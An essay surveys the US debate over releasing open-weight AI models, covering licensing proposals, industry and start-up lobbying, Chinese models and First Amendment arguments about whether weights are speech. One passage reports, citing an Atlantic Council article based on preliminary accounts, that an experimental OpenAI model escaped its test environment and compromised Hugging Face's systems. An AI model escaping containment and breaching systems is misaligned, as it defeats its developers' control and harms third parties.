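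In 2024 the evidence favoured the developers. No model, open or closed, could fully carry out the attacks that Gladstone feared, and the best open models were well behind the best closed ones. The developers' case looks weaker two years later. In June 2026 The Information noted a Wall Street Journal report that models from Chinese companies such as Z.ai had matched Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable closed models, in some cybersecurity work. That is a second-hand account of some tasks in one field, and it does not show that open models have caught up in general. A model's skill at hacking is also weak evidence about the risk of biological weapons, because making them takes materials and laboratory practice as well.

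Developers' own lobbying shows how much they rely on the gap between open and closed models. According to The Information, American companies such as Reflection AI, which Nvidia backs heavily, have asked the Trump administration for lighter rules on open models because those models are less advanced than closed ones. That argument no longer holds once open models catch up. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, and Kevin Xu came close to conceding this in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026). They denied that AI changes the general case for open source but thought open models that may reach the frontier were worth monitoring for security.

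Advocates of restrictions have meanwhile put the burden of proof on developers. The Centre for Future Generations wants release to depend on demonstrated safety, with thresholds set by AI safety institutes and outside experts. Under that approach, a developer who cannot measure marginal risk has to wait. Mozilla and its allies wanted the government to show that a release added danger before restricting anything. Measurements of marginal risk were so poor in 2024 that whichever side had the burden of proof was likely to lose.

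### Does openness help outsiders find flaws?

Howard compared closed models to "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy to keep a system safe, which security experts have long distrusted. He asked readers how much safer they would feel if the world's leading academics in cybersecurity and biological weapons could study the best models directly and share what they learned. Lambert and Xu cited a programmers' saying, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

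Open-source software has earned this reputation. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) notes that more than 60% of websites run on open-source servers such as Apache and Nginx. But that evidence is about software that people can read. A programmer can find the faulty line in a web server, correct it and send the correction to everyone, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Many of the discoveries that matter most for safety are also not faults that anyone can correct. If an outsider finds that a published model gives good advice on making a toxin, the finding is valuable, but the people who want the advice won't install the repaired version.

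Much of the developers' case still stands. Researchers need access to weights to study how models work inside and to test whether safety training survives changes to the model. Even under Gladstone's plan, some safety research would use public open models, and the results would be shared with everyone. Edouard Harris also acknowledged this research benefit, so the dispute is about the most capable models, where outsiders have the most to learn and a mistake would do the most harm.

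In one striking recent case, defenders needed an open-weight model. In July 2026, according to an article by JP Schnapper-Casteras for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hosted models, which companies run on their own servers, blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines for the forensic analysis.

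Schnapper-Casteras relied on preliminary accounts, and he is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. If his account is right, the episode supports the developers' case in two ways. The danger came from a largely closed company, as the Mozilla signatories had said it could, and the victim found an open model useful when closed ones refused. Investigating an attack requires handling malicious code, and a filter on a company's server can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

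But attackers also value the lack of a filter. A company could also meet the investigators' need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of its model, and some laboratories run such programmes. The open-source developer who writes as antirez complains that maintainers left out of these programmes can't find all the bugs they could, but he also says that people with bad intentions can train open-weight models further for attacks. He thinks models will soon be dangerous enough that the safeguards have to sit inside the laboratories under strong common rules, and he wants an international safety organisation to judge whether a model is safe. His position is far from Howard's in 2023, though he strongly sympathises with open source.

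The breach also weakens a premise of Howard's essay. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model harms nobody until somebody uses it, and he concluded that the law should regulate use. OpenAI's model was still experimental when it got out. Howard's premise survives if testing counts as use, but rules that apply only once a product reaches a hospital or a bank would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

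### Do restrictions concentrate power?

Here the developers' case has become stronger. Howard predicted that a few companies would own the best models and set the terms on which everybody else could use them. Brooks made a similar argument in 2025, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) summarises. He feared a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on digital services they cannot inspect, adapt or control, and he criticised OpenAI and Meta for moving towards closed models.

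Lambert and Xu write that Anthropic recently reduced its most advanced model's abilities when customers used it to improve somebody else's model. A company may have decent reasons for that, but customers have to accept it unless they have an alternative, such as downloadable weights. The programmer Armin Ronacher made the point more moderately, accepting that some restrictions may be defensible but not wanting companies to control the story that keeping people out is good for them.

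Advocates of restrictions reply that rules covering only the few most capable models would burden the giants and never reach small developers. Mowshowitz pointed out that proposals like Gladstone's hurt the major companies first. A cap on training would have stopped OpenAI and Google as well as Meta, so a firm seeking dominance would be unlikely to ask for one. But he also saw a problem with setting the cap at the level of existing models. Firms that already had a GPT-4 could keep selling it while nobody else could build one, and he did not want to give them a permanent monopoly. Gladstone's example figures would have done roughly that unless the government also withdrew the existing models, which he thought neither wise nor enforceable.

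The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered the threshold reply in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It judged that testing by capability, with smaller developers exempt, was the right structure, but that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. It also observed that restricting weights hinders weaker attackers but does little against anyone who can pay for a training run or steal a model. Howard had concluded from the same fact that criminals and rich governments would have full access and law-abiding people would not.

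That conclusion relied on the claim that theft was almost unstoppable. Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that there were no reports of anyone successfully stealing a leading laboratory's weights, which puzzled him because he thought the laboratories' security was poor. Advocates of restrictions would still see some value in a law that kept weights from most criminals but not from the best-funded spies, because they worry about the many people who might do harm with a free download, few of whom could steal the weights themselves.

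Openness also spreads power less widely than its supporters tend to suggest. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. Volunteers and start-ups can adapt a published model but can rarely afford to train one on that scale, so they depend on large companies to keep publishing. A company can stop whenever its interests change, as Brooks's complaint about Meta and OpenAI shows. Free release can even help a large company entrench itself if it draws developers to the company's tools and undercuts rivals that need to charge.

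Each side also expects the other's policy to end in surveillance. Howard argued that a limit on training can't work unless the government monitors personal computers, because gamers could connect their machines over the internet and train a large model together. Mowshowitz wrote that if dangerous weights are public, the government will eventually have to control every device that can run or fine-tune a model, whereas large training runs happen in a few places that are easy to find. On present evidence, Mowshowitz is closer to the truth about training, since the strongest models still come from enormous data centres and nobody has trained one on gamers' spare capacity. His claim that releasing dangerous weights would lead to control of every device is still a prediction.

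As models improve, both Howard's argument and the advocates' get stronger, because a very capable model is worth more to anyone shut out of it and more dangerous in the wrong hands. Howard's answer to the danger was that most people are not bad, so if everyone has the model, defenders will far outnumber attackers. That may hold for software, where a good programmer can fix a vulnerability within hours of finding it. It is much less convincing for a new disease, where one attacker can act faster than any number of well-equipped defenders can develop a vaccine.

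### Would publication move abroad?

TIME asked Greg Allen, who had doubted that Washington would cap training, about outlawing large open models. He sympathised with the view that open models make the risks harder for policymakers to handle, TIME reports, but he wondered whether the open-source community would simply move to Europe. He objected that American law has a limited reach and that a proposal has to take the rest of the world into account.

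Mowshowitz agreed about the plan as written. He expected its low thresholds to gravely harm American competitiveness and drive AI development overseas, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China. With his own higher thresholds, he expected little effect until models became much more powerful. Some powerful open models already came from other countries. The families IEEE Spectrum listed when it described the dispute included Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral, from France, as well as Meta's Llama.

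Gladstone's plan also dealt with foreign developers. It ended with a treaty, an international agency to enforce the same limits everywhere, and joint controls with allies on the supply of advanced chips. Gladstone acknowledged that too much regulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and so weaken the control the plan relied on. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why China would sign. He did give advocates one good argument, that China at the time got almost all its AI abilities from the United States by spying, training on American models' output, and downloading American weights. On that view, an American ban would have slowed foreign developers too.

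This was a reasonable position in March 2024, but much of it is now out of date. The Information reported in June 2026 that the leading open models came from China. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said his company had kept its AI spending flat despite rising use, partly by experimenting with Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7. Lambert and Xu say American companies in coding and legal services use open models every day, including Chinese ones.

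The United States never passed a ban, yet the lead in open models went to China, so the developers can't cite that shift as proof that restrictions push publication abroad. Companies still warn that they do, as in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Lambert and Xu blame a lack of American investment in open models. The shift does show how little an American ban could now achieve by itself. Such a law can hold back only the abilities that American developers would publish and foreign ones can't match. That margin could have been months or more when Meta had the strongest open models, but it is close to nothing where the best open models are already foreign.

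The argument about foreign publication has grown stronger as Chinese open models have improved, while the argument about marginal risk has grown weaker. A government that takes the danger seriously but cannot stop publication abroad can mainly either negotiate with the countries where the publishers are or try to stop its own citizens from using what they publish. According to Schnapper-Casteras, policymakers in Washington have begun to consider measures that could amount to a ban on access to Chinese open models. He asks how such a law would treat an American company running one on its own servers, or a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved.

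## Why did Meta and venture investors join the opposition?

Most of the developers who objected to licensing had little influence in Washington, but Meta and the venture investors who fund AI start-ups had a great deal. Both expected to profit from models that anyone could download, and at times they said so plainly. They also argued, perhaps correctly, that openness makes AI safer and stops a few companies from controlling it.

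### Yann LeCun's case against licensing

Yann LeCun, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind today's AI, was Meta's chief AI scientist when the two proposals came out. He had been arguing against such ideas since 2023. In June of that year he called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In September he appeared before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. His written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), introduced him as both a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist, so he had academic standing on AI risk while working for a company with a large stake in the issue.

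In a post on X on 29 October 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture of the industry. He told scientists who warned of catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If regulation wiped out open-source AI, he wrote, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI platforms, and through them "people's entire digital diet". He worried about the effect on democracy and cultural diversity. According to The Decoder, he considered such concentrated control the most dangerous scenario imaginable.

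LeCun's warning about a few dominant companies is close to Howard's, and it holds whether or not Altman and the others were sincere. Unlike Howard, LeCun dismissed the danger from AI itself. He argued that AI is not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control", as quoted in Futurism, so he saw little to weigh against the harm of concentrated power. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at even a few percent could share his fear of those companies and still want permits for a handful of models.

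The three people LeCun accused of lobbying were all rivals of Meta, his employer, which had lobbyists of its own. An Associated Press story that December, *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), in The Star, reported that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying hard for different rules that suited them. But LeCun's later career suggests that he believed what he said. He has since founded AMI Labs, a company that TechCentral.ie describes as open source.

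All of these statements came before March 2024, so none was a reply to Gladstone or the Center for AI Policy. In covering Gladstone's plan, The Decoder cited LeCun's general view that open source is an important building block for safer AI, but included no reply from him. Neither LeCun nor Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, appears to have answered either group by name.

### Zuckerberg's business reasons

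In July 2024, when Meta published its largest Llama 3 model, Zuckerberg set out the company's position in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected open-source AI to overtake closed models, as the open-source Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that companies once sold. He argued that customers wanted to adapt models to their own needs, keep their data private, pay less and avoid dependence on one supplier.

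Zuckerberg also explained what Meta would gain by publishing Llama. He complained that Apple's fees and rules for phone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want another company to have the same control over Meta in AI. Publishing Llama would encourage outsiders to write tools for it and chip makers to tune their hardware to it, and Meta would benefit from their work. He expected competition to be so intense that giving away any one model would not reduce Meta's lead by much. Meta had also saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them.

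His most revealing reason was that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models. A company that does, such as OpenAI, loses customers when a comparable model is free, but Meta sells advertising and loses almost nothing. That difference can explain why the two companies disagreed about regulation even if both argued in good faith. It also made Meta's support for openness conditional, since Meta would have had much less reason to publish its models if it sold access to them or had one far ahead of everyone else's.

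Others doubted that Meta would have embraced openness if it had not come late to AI, according to an AFP profile in The Star, *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). They suspected it was giving away a powerful model to disrupt the competition. Zuckerberg's own reasons are compatible with this, since a company that is behind has little model revenue to protect and gains more when its rivals' products lose value.

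On safety, Zuckerberg argued that outsiders could examine open models, and that governments and large institutions, with far more computing power, could use them to keep bad actors in check. The argument about computing power, like Howard's that defenders outnumber attackers, applies better to cyberattacks than to biological weapons. Zuckerberg also thought closing American models would not keep them from China, which could steal them. He accused the companies selling closed models of lobbying governments against open source.

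### Andreessen Horowitz's case

Andreessen Horowitz is a Californian venture-capital firm, which buys stakes in young technology companies and profits if they grow. Many of these companies build products on top of AI models. For example, a start-up might charge a clinic $100 a month for software that writes up medical notes, and pay $40 of that to the company whose model it uses. If it could run an open model for $10 instead, it would have $30 more to spend on growth or lower prices, which would make both the start-up and the investor's stake worth more.

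The firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, made the competition argument in a 2024 opinion article, soon after senators published a bipartisan roadmap for AI policy. He wrote that large incumbents had used the Senate's AI forums to promote licensing that would "largely cut out competitors". He treated restrictions on open-source technology as part of the same effort to extend Big Tech's dominance. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) presents the firm's case at length.

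They cite economic research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. They also point to Home Assistant, which began as one programmer's script for controlling his lights. He posted the code, others improved it, and by 2024 millions of people had installed it.

These examples are good evidence that free, adaptable software creates value, but weaker evidence against a rule that covers only the most powerful models. Ramaswamy and Perault quote the technology writers Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo, who say of open models that "smaller is often good enough". If so, the clinic's start-up would manage well with a model that no regulator had reason to restrict. The objection is therefore stronger against Gladstone's example thresholds, which would have restricted quite ordinary models, than against the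 Center's bill, which let developers publish anything below the high-concern tier.

On security, Ramaswamy and Perault repeat the developers' argument about outside scrutiny and cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 78% of business users said open source improves security. The survey was about software, so it has the same weakness as the evidence from web servers. They also want the law to punish people who misuse general-purpose tools rather than restrict the tools themselves, which was Howard's position in 2023.

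China gets much more attention in their paper than it did in the 2023 debate. According to Ramaswamy and Perault, 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and by January 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. A study by the firm and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, found that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. That share is probably too high, since OpenRouter's customers shop around between models and are more likely than most to choose cheap ones. But the other figures also suggest that Chinese models are widely used, and Lambert and Xu describe a shift toward them among American companies.

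Ramaswamy and Perault partly blame American politics for some developers' decisions to keep their models closed. They argue that talk of licensing and bans after ChatGPT appeared made publishing a model look risky. They cite Amodei's Senate testimony that bad actors could repurpose open models for biological attacks, and Hinton's comparison of publishing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. They also mention the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk; a licensing proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley; and California's SB 1047. They don't mention Gladstone or the Center for AI Policy, although both went further in writing than most of the people they cite. Neither group's document had a sponsor, so lobbyists had less reason to worry about them than about senators and a bill before a state legislature.

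The firm wants government support as well as freedom from restrictions. Ramaswamy and Perault ask the government to buy open-source tools, fund research on them and set up an institute that gives start-ups and researchers cheap computing power. All of this would help the companies the firm invests in.

### The start-ups' letter of 22 July 2026

By 2026 open models faced a different threat, a possible US ban on Chinese models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had announced Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models outright, though a White House official called such reports "baseless speculation". The two letters that American companies sent in July were about this possible ban, not Gladstone's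 plan or the Center's bill.

The first letter came from the Little Tech Association, a new group with about 200 member companies. The letter is often attributed to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which is one of the association's founding members and largest funders, along with Proton, Replit and Yelp, as Axios reported in *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The association wrote to the president and senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. It argued that American leadership needs both strong American open-weight models and continued access to the open-weight models already available around the world, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*.

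*"Imposto sobre IA"* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, gave the fullest account of the association's five principles. The first was that American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. This would allow a ban in an extreme case, but the government would have to prove the danger, whereas the Center's bill required the developer of a high-concern model to qualify for a permit. The association also accepted stricter rules for models controlled from adversary countries when federal agencies or critical infrastructure use them, but it did not want those rules to apply merely because an American company hosts or fine-tunes a public model.

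The association also pointed out that anyone can easily copy published weights across borders, so controls after release are hard to enforce. Edouard Harris had used the same fact to argue for acting before release. Washington can do that with an American company but not with Moonshot.

The letter cited a survey of founders connected with Y Combinator. Nearly half of the companies that responded said they ran most of their production work on open-weight models, usually with American hosting providers or on their own hardware. Nobody outside the association has verified the figure, and founders who depend on open models had the most reason to respond.

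Spending data shows a much smaller figure for businesses in general. Ramp, which processes company spending, found that 6.1% of its customers that paid for AI in July 2026 paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ramp's customers include all kinds of businesses, and a start-up that runs a model on its own machines would not show up in the platform figure. Together they suggest that open models matter a great deal to a small group of young software companies but much less, so far, to other businesses.

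Suhail Doshi, a member of the association who founded the start-up Particle, predicted that under a ban hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and the survivors would have to buy from Anthropic. "Instantly" is probably an exaggeration, since most companies could switch to an American model, open or closed. But they would pay more, and a start-up with thin margins might not survive the increase.

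The association also published a YouGov poll of 1,275 American adults, in which 71% said big technology companies have too much power. Harry Godfrey, the association's director, interpreted this as a desire for competition. But nearly half of the respondents trusted no institution to manage AI, not even small businesses, so the poll is weak support for leaving its management to start-ups.

### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

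Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a three-page letter from 25 companies and organisations. The letter is most associated with Nvidia, but *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says Microsoft shepherded it, and Fortune described the two companies as leading the coalition together. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving its push to ban Chinese models, but does not mention China.

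The signatories conceded the advocates' central factual point. They wrote that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" because a developer cannot control a model after release, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Edouard Harris had said much the same in 2024. But the signatories argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter discusses only cybersecurity in any detail and omits biological weapons and loss of control, so it does not fully answer Gladstone, but Nvidia and the other signatories were not trying to. They objected to "premature restrictions", not to all restrictions.

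The signatories also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, as a normal technique, but agreed that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models deserve a targeted legal response. On the day of the start-ups' letter, Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and Moonshot had not responded. Kratsios also distinguished legitimate distillation from theft on an industrial scale, so the two sides disagreed over what the government should do about the theft.

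OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed on the first day, as The News International noted in *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. OpenAI signed within a day or so, and Google joined over the same weekend. Anthropic, which has warned most publicly about open models at the frontier, did not sign. IT-Online printed a list of 77 names a few days later, and Willison counted 235 on 2 August.

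The coalition is narrower than the count of signatories suggests. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub both signed, as did IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed, along with the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that launched with the two firms as partners. Many of the other signatories are start-ups that depend on such investors.

### What the signatories stood to gain

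Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that how a company makes money helps predict its position. The table lists some signatories' arguments alongside their interests.

| Signatory | What it argued | What it stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Open development produces stronger defences | Sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them |
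| Microsoft | Customers should not depend on a single model provider | Sells cloud computing and software, which benefit when models are cheap, but also resells OpenAI's models |
| Meta | Openness is safer and prevents control by a few firms | Earns its money from advertising and can draw on outsiders' improvements |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Open models help start-ups and keep America ahead of China | Owns stakes in companies that would pay less for AI |
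| Y Combinator, through the Little Tech Association | A ban would raise costs and entrench incumbents | Backs start-ups that run on open models |
| Mozilla | Public scrutiny makes technology safer | Sells no leading model; promoting openness is its mission |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed the common letter | Sell access to closed models, whose prices fall when good models are free |

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, as with cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. AI models are complements to what Nvidia, Microsoft and most start-ups sell, so these companies want models to be cheap. Mowshowitz centred his reply to the letter, in *AI #179 Part 2*, on this point. He accepted that this was normal business behaviour but thought nobody should mistake it for a moral stand. He also quoted people who mocked Microsoft and Nvidia for warning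 against dependence on one supplier while keeping Windows and Nvidia's own software closed.

In *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the venture firm Foundation Capital conceded that "everyone in this fight is self-interested." It argued that the signatories' interests at least match those of their customers, who also want lower prices and more choice. That is a good argument about prices, but it does not extend to catastrophic risk, because a misused model might harm many people who never bought anything from these companies.

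Nearly all the signatories would have gained from the policy they wanted, so their signatures are weak evidence that open models are safe. OpenAI and Google signed against their apparent interest, which would normally be more persuasive, but they gave up nothing by signing. Foundation Capital suspected OpenAI of endorsing the letter in public while pursuing the opposite in private. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models.

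### Meta's retreat and partial return

Meta's support for openness used to cost it money, because it spent heavily on training the Llama models and then gave them away. It became less willing to do so in July 2025, a year after Zuckerberg's letter, when he published a manifesto on "personal superintelligence". He wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its open releases. Zuckerberg's caution was a change for Meta, where LeCun had ridiculed the idea of an existential threat from AI two years earlier.

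By mid-2026 Meta had stepped back from open release. Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 that April, began a new line of models. Meta still signed the July letter on its first day, but the letter made requests only of policymakers and did not commit Meta to anything. On 10 August Meta published an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower barriers for open models, the Hindustan Times reported.

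This history fits Zuckerberg's business reasons of 2024 better than LeCun's principles. If the great danger is that a few companies will control AI, that danger grows as models improve, so Meta should have held on to openness more firmly. The theory that Meta published its models' weights only because it was behind doesn't fully fit either, since it pulled back while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still ahead.

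Meta's timing also fits poorly with Ramaswamy and Perault's argument that the political climate after ChatGPT was to blame for the weakness of American open models. Meta published its strongest open models while policymakers in Washington were considering licensing. Zuckerberg announced his new caution in the same month that the White House included a section on encouraging open-weight AI in its national plan.

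## What did civil-liberties groups object to?

Civil-liberties groups mainly argued that posting a model's weights is a form of publishing, and that the law doesn't let the government make people ask permission before they publish. Only Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute seems to have named either of the 2024 proposals when making this objection. He called the Center for AI Policy's bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint".

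A prior restraint stops speech before anyone hears it, whereas an ordinary penalty comes afterwards. Duffield's statement, as thezvi quoted it, gave no reasons. Mowshowitz replied that Cato was crying wolf. He wanted critics to say which bills a court would readily strike down, which were doubtful and which would survive, preferably with probabilities, and he thought Cato's writers condemned everything in the same tone. That is a reason to discount Duffield's confidence, but it doesn't show he was wrong about the bill. The word "unprecedented" was certainly wrong, because Maryland once made exhibitors submit films to censors, and in the 1990s the federal government required a licence to publish encryption software online. People challenged both practices in court, and those cases supply much of the law on the question.

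### What CDT told the Commerce Department

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) made the fullest statement by a rights group in its 40 pages of comments for the federal consultation on open models. CDT submitted them on 27 March 2024, sixteen days after Gladstone's plan came out, but did not discuss the plan, although a footnote cites an earlier Gladstone survey of AI research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported the best-known lawsuit over encryption software, does not appear to have responded to either proposal by name.

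CDT worried that concentrated power would affect more than prices and competition. If most large employers screened job applicants with the same closed model, an applicant it misjudged would be rejected by all of them, where previously a second employer might have decided differently. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Like LeCun, CDT also feared the effect on politics and culture if a handful of companies decided what models may express. It conceded that openness does not always prevent concentration, since Google had strengthened its own position by giving away its mobile operating system and browser.

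CDT found no evidence that open models at the time added materially to the danger of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it admitted that it had no access to classified information. It could not rule out that later models would, and it wanted the government to develop the ability to detect any that did. For biological weapons, it preferred safeguards at the laboratories that handle DNA, much as Howard had. CDT was open to some restrictions but opposed broad rules written before anyone had evidence of the harm, and it thought the Constitution supported its position.

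### Is code speech?

The constitutional argument is that code can be speech, that publishing weights is publishing code, and that a law requiring a permit before publication is a prior restraint, which courts almost always strike down. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) argues more briefly that code is speech, AI models are code, and the government therefore has no business controlling them.

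Most people who make the free-speech argument start with Bernstein v. Department of Justice. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, so he sued. A federal judge ruled that his code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held the licensing scheme unconstitutional by two votes to one.

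According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), the Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, regulators loosened the rules before the court could rule again, and the case ended a few years later on a technicality. Bernstein won in practice because he could publish, but his case produced no final appellate ruling. CounterPunch cites the opinion without mentioning its withdrawal. CDT quotes it at length but mentions the withdrawal in a footnote.

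Two other appeals court rulings support the claim that code can be speech, so it doesn't depend on Bernstein. Junger v. Daley (2000) held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, Universal City Studios v. Corley said that even object code can be expressive. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, while object code is the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

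Corley, however, is an awkward precedent for opponents of licensing. The judges agreed that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld the ban on posting it because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it conveyed. A court could likewise accept that weights are speech and still uphold a ban on publishing them.

### Are weights code?

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher argued that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not the weights. Engineers write those algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, but nobody reads or debates trillions of weights one by one. Weights are instructions for a machine, so Mark and Scher compared them to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. That overstates the ruling,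 which covered encryption software "in its source code form" and did not settle the status of object code.

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, and Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, so neither is neutral. But CDT, on the other side, saw the same weakness. It wrote that weights are not code but more like a vast database that only a machine can read, and that this might matter because the courts in the encryption cases had stressed that at least some people could read the software.

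Being unreadable to people doesn't by itself disqualify weights as speech. Nobody can read a music file by eye either, and a law requiring a permit to post songs online would plainly restrict speech. The better distinction is that a music file plays what a musician recorded, while weights produce sentences that nobody has yet written. CDT also answered this point, arguing that weights distil an enormous amount of human writing and that anyone who runs them receives text. They may therefore be more expressive than an encryption program, which expresses nothing when it runs. The Constitution protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak.

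Lawyers disagree about whether a model's output is speech. Peter Salib, a law professor whom Mark and Scher cite, argues that it is not. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, emphasizes the listener's rights, noting that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher argue that text a person produces with a model is probably that person's speech, but that the model has no rights of its own.

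The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers express themselves when they choose training data, fine-tune a model, write its standing instructions or filter its answers. It made the same argument in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit against a chatbot company. This is a strong objection to a law about what chatbots may say to users, such as California's. It is less persuasive against a rule triggered by a model's ability to break into computers, since few developers would describe that ability as something they wanted to express.

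Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans convey ideas among architects and engineers even though a city may regulate the lift shafts. But a building code governs the building, and an architect can still publish the drawings for an unsafe tower. With weights, the design and the product are the same file, so anyone who copies it has a working model. Courts have separate rules for publishing a design and for distributing a dangerous product, and releasing weights does both.

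Nobody knows how a court would decide. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher likewise advise legislators to assume strong protection, so that courts don't strike down a law after regulators have begun to rely on it.

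### Is a permit a prior restraint?

If weights are speech, a licence requirement for releasing them is probably a prior restraint. CDT expected a court to view any such requirement that way, and Mark and Scher agreed, but they distinguished classic prior restraints from administrative ones. A classic restraint is an order such as one forbidding a newspaper to print a story, while an administrative one requires people to get approval from an office before they speak. Courts almost never allow the classic kind, but they do allow administrative ones if the office works under strict rules.

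Those rules come largely from Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the film-censorship case. According to Mark and Scher, the standards for approval must be clear, the decision must be prompt, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

The Center for AI Policy's bill would have done reasonably well on two of these, because it set a 60-day limit for decisions and allowed appeals to the courts. It would have done badly on the others, because it left most of the scoring criteria unwritten and expected developers to show that they deserved a permit. It also let officials consider an applicant's reputation, which, with the unwritten criteria, is close to the open-ended discretion that worries courts most. Duffield's conclusion therefore looks plausible for the bill as drafted, if weights are speech. The word "abjectly" is harder to defend,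 since Congress could have fixed these faults without giving up the permit system.

Gladstone's ban on publishing powerful models' weights would be harder to defend, because it has no application process that could be made fair. Mark and Scher warn that outright prohibitions come dangerously close to classic prior restraints. The plan's proposal to block research papers would be the hardest to defend. Although they are sympathetic to keeping some AI research secret, Mark and Scher concede that the First Amendment covers academic research and that enforcing such secrecy would be a classic prior restraint.

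### Do such restraints always fail?

Courts nearly always rule against the government when it tries to stop a publisher from printing information. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. As Mark and Scher interpret the case, the test is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. They know of one striking exception. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

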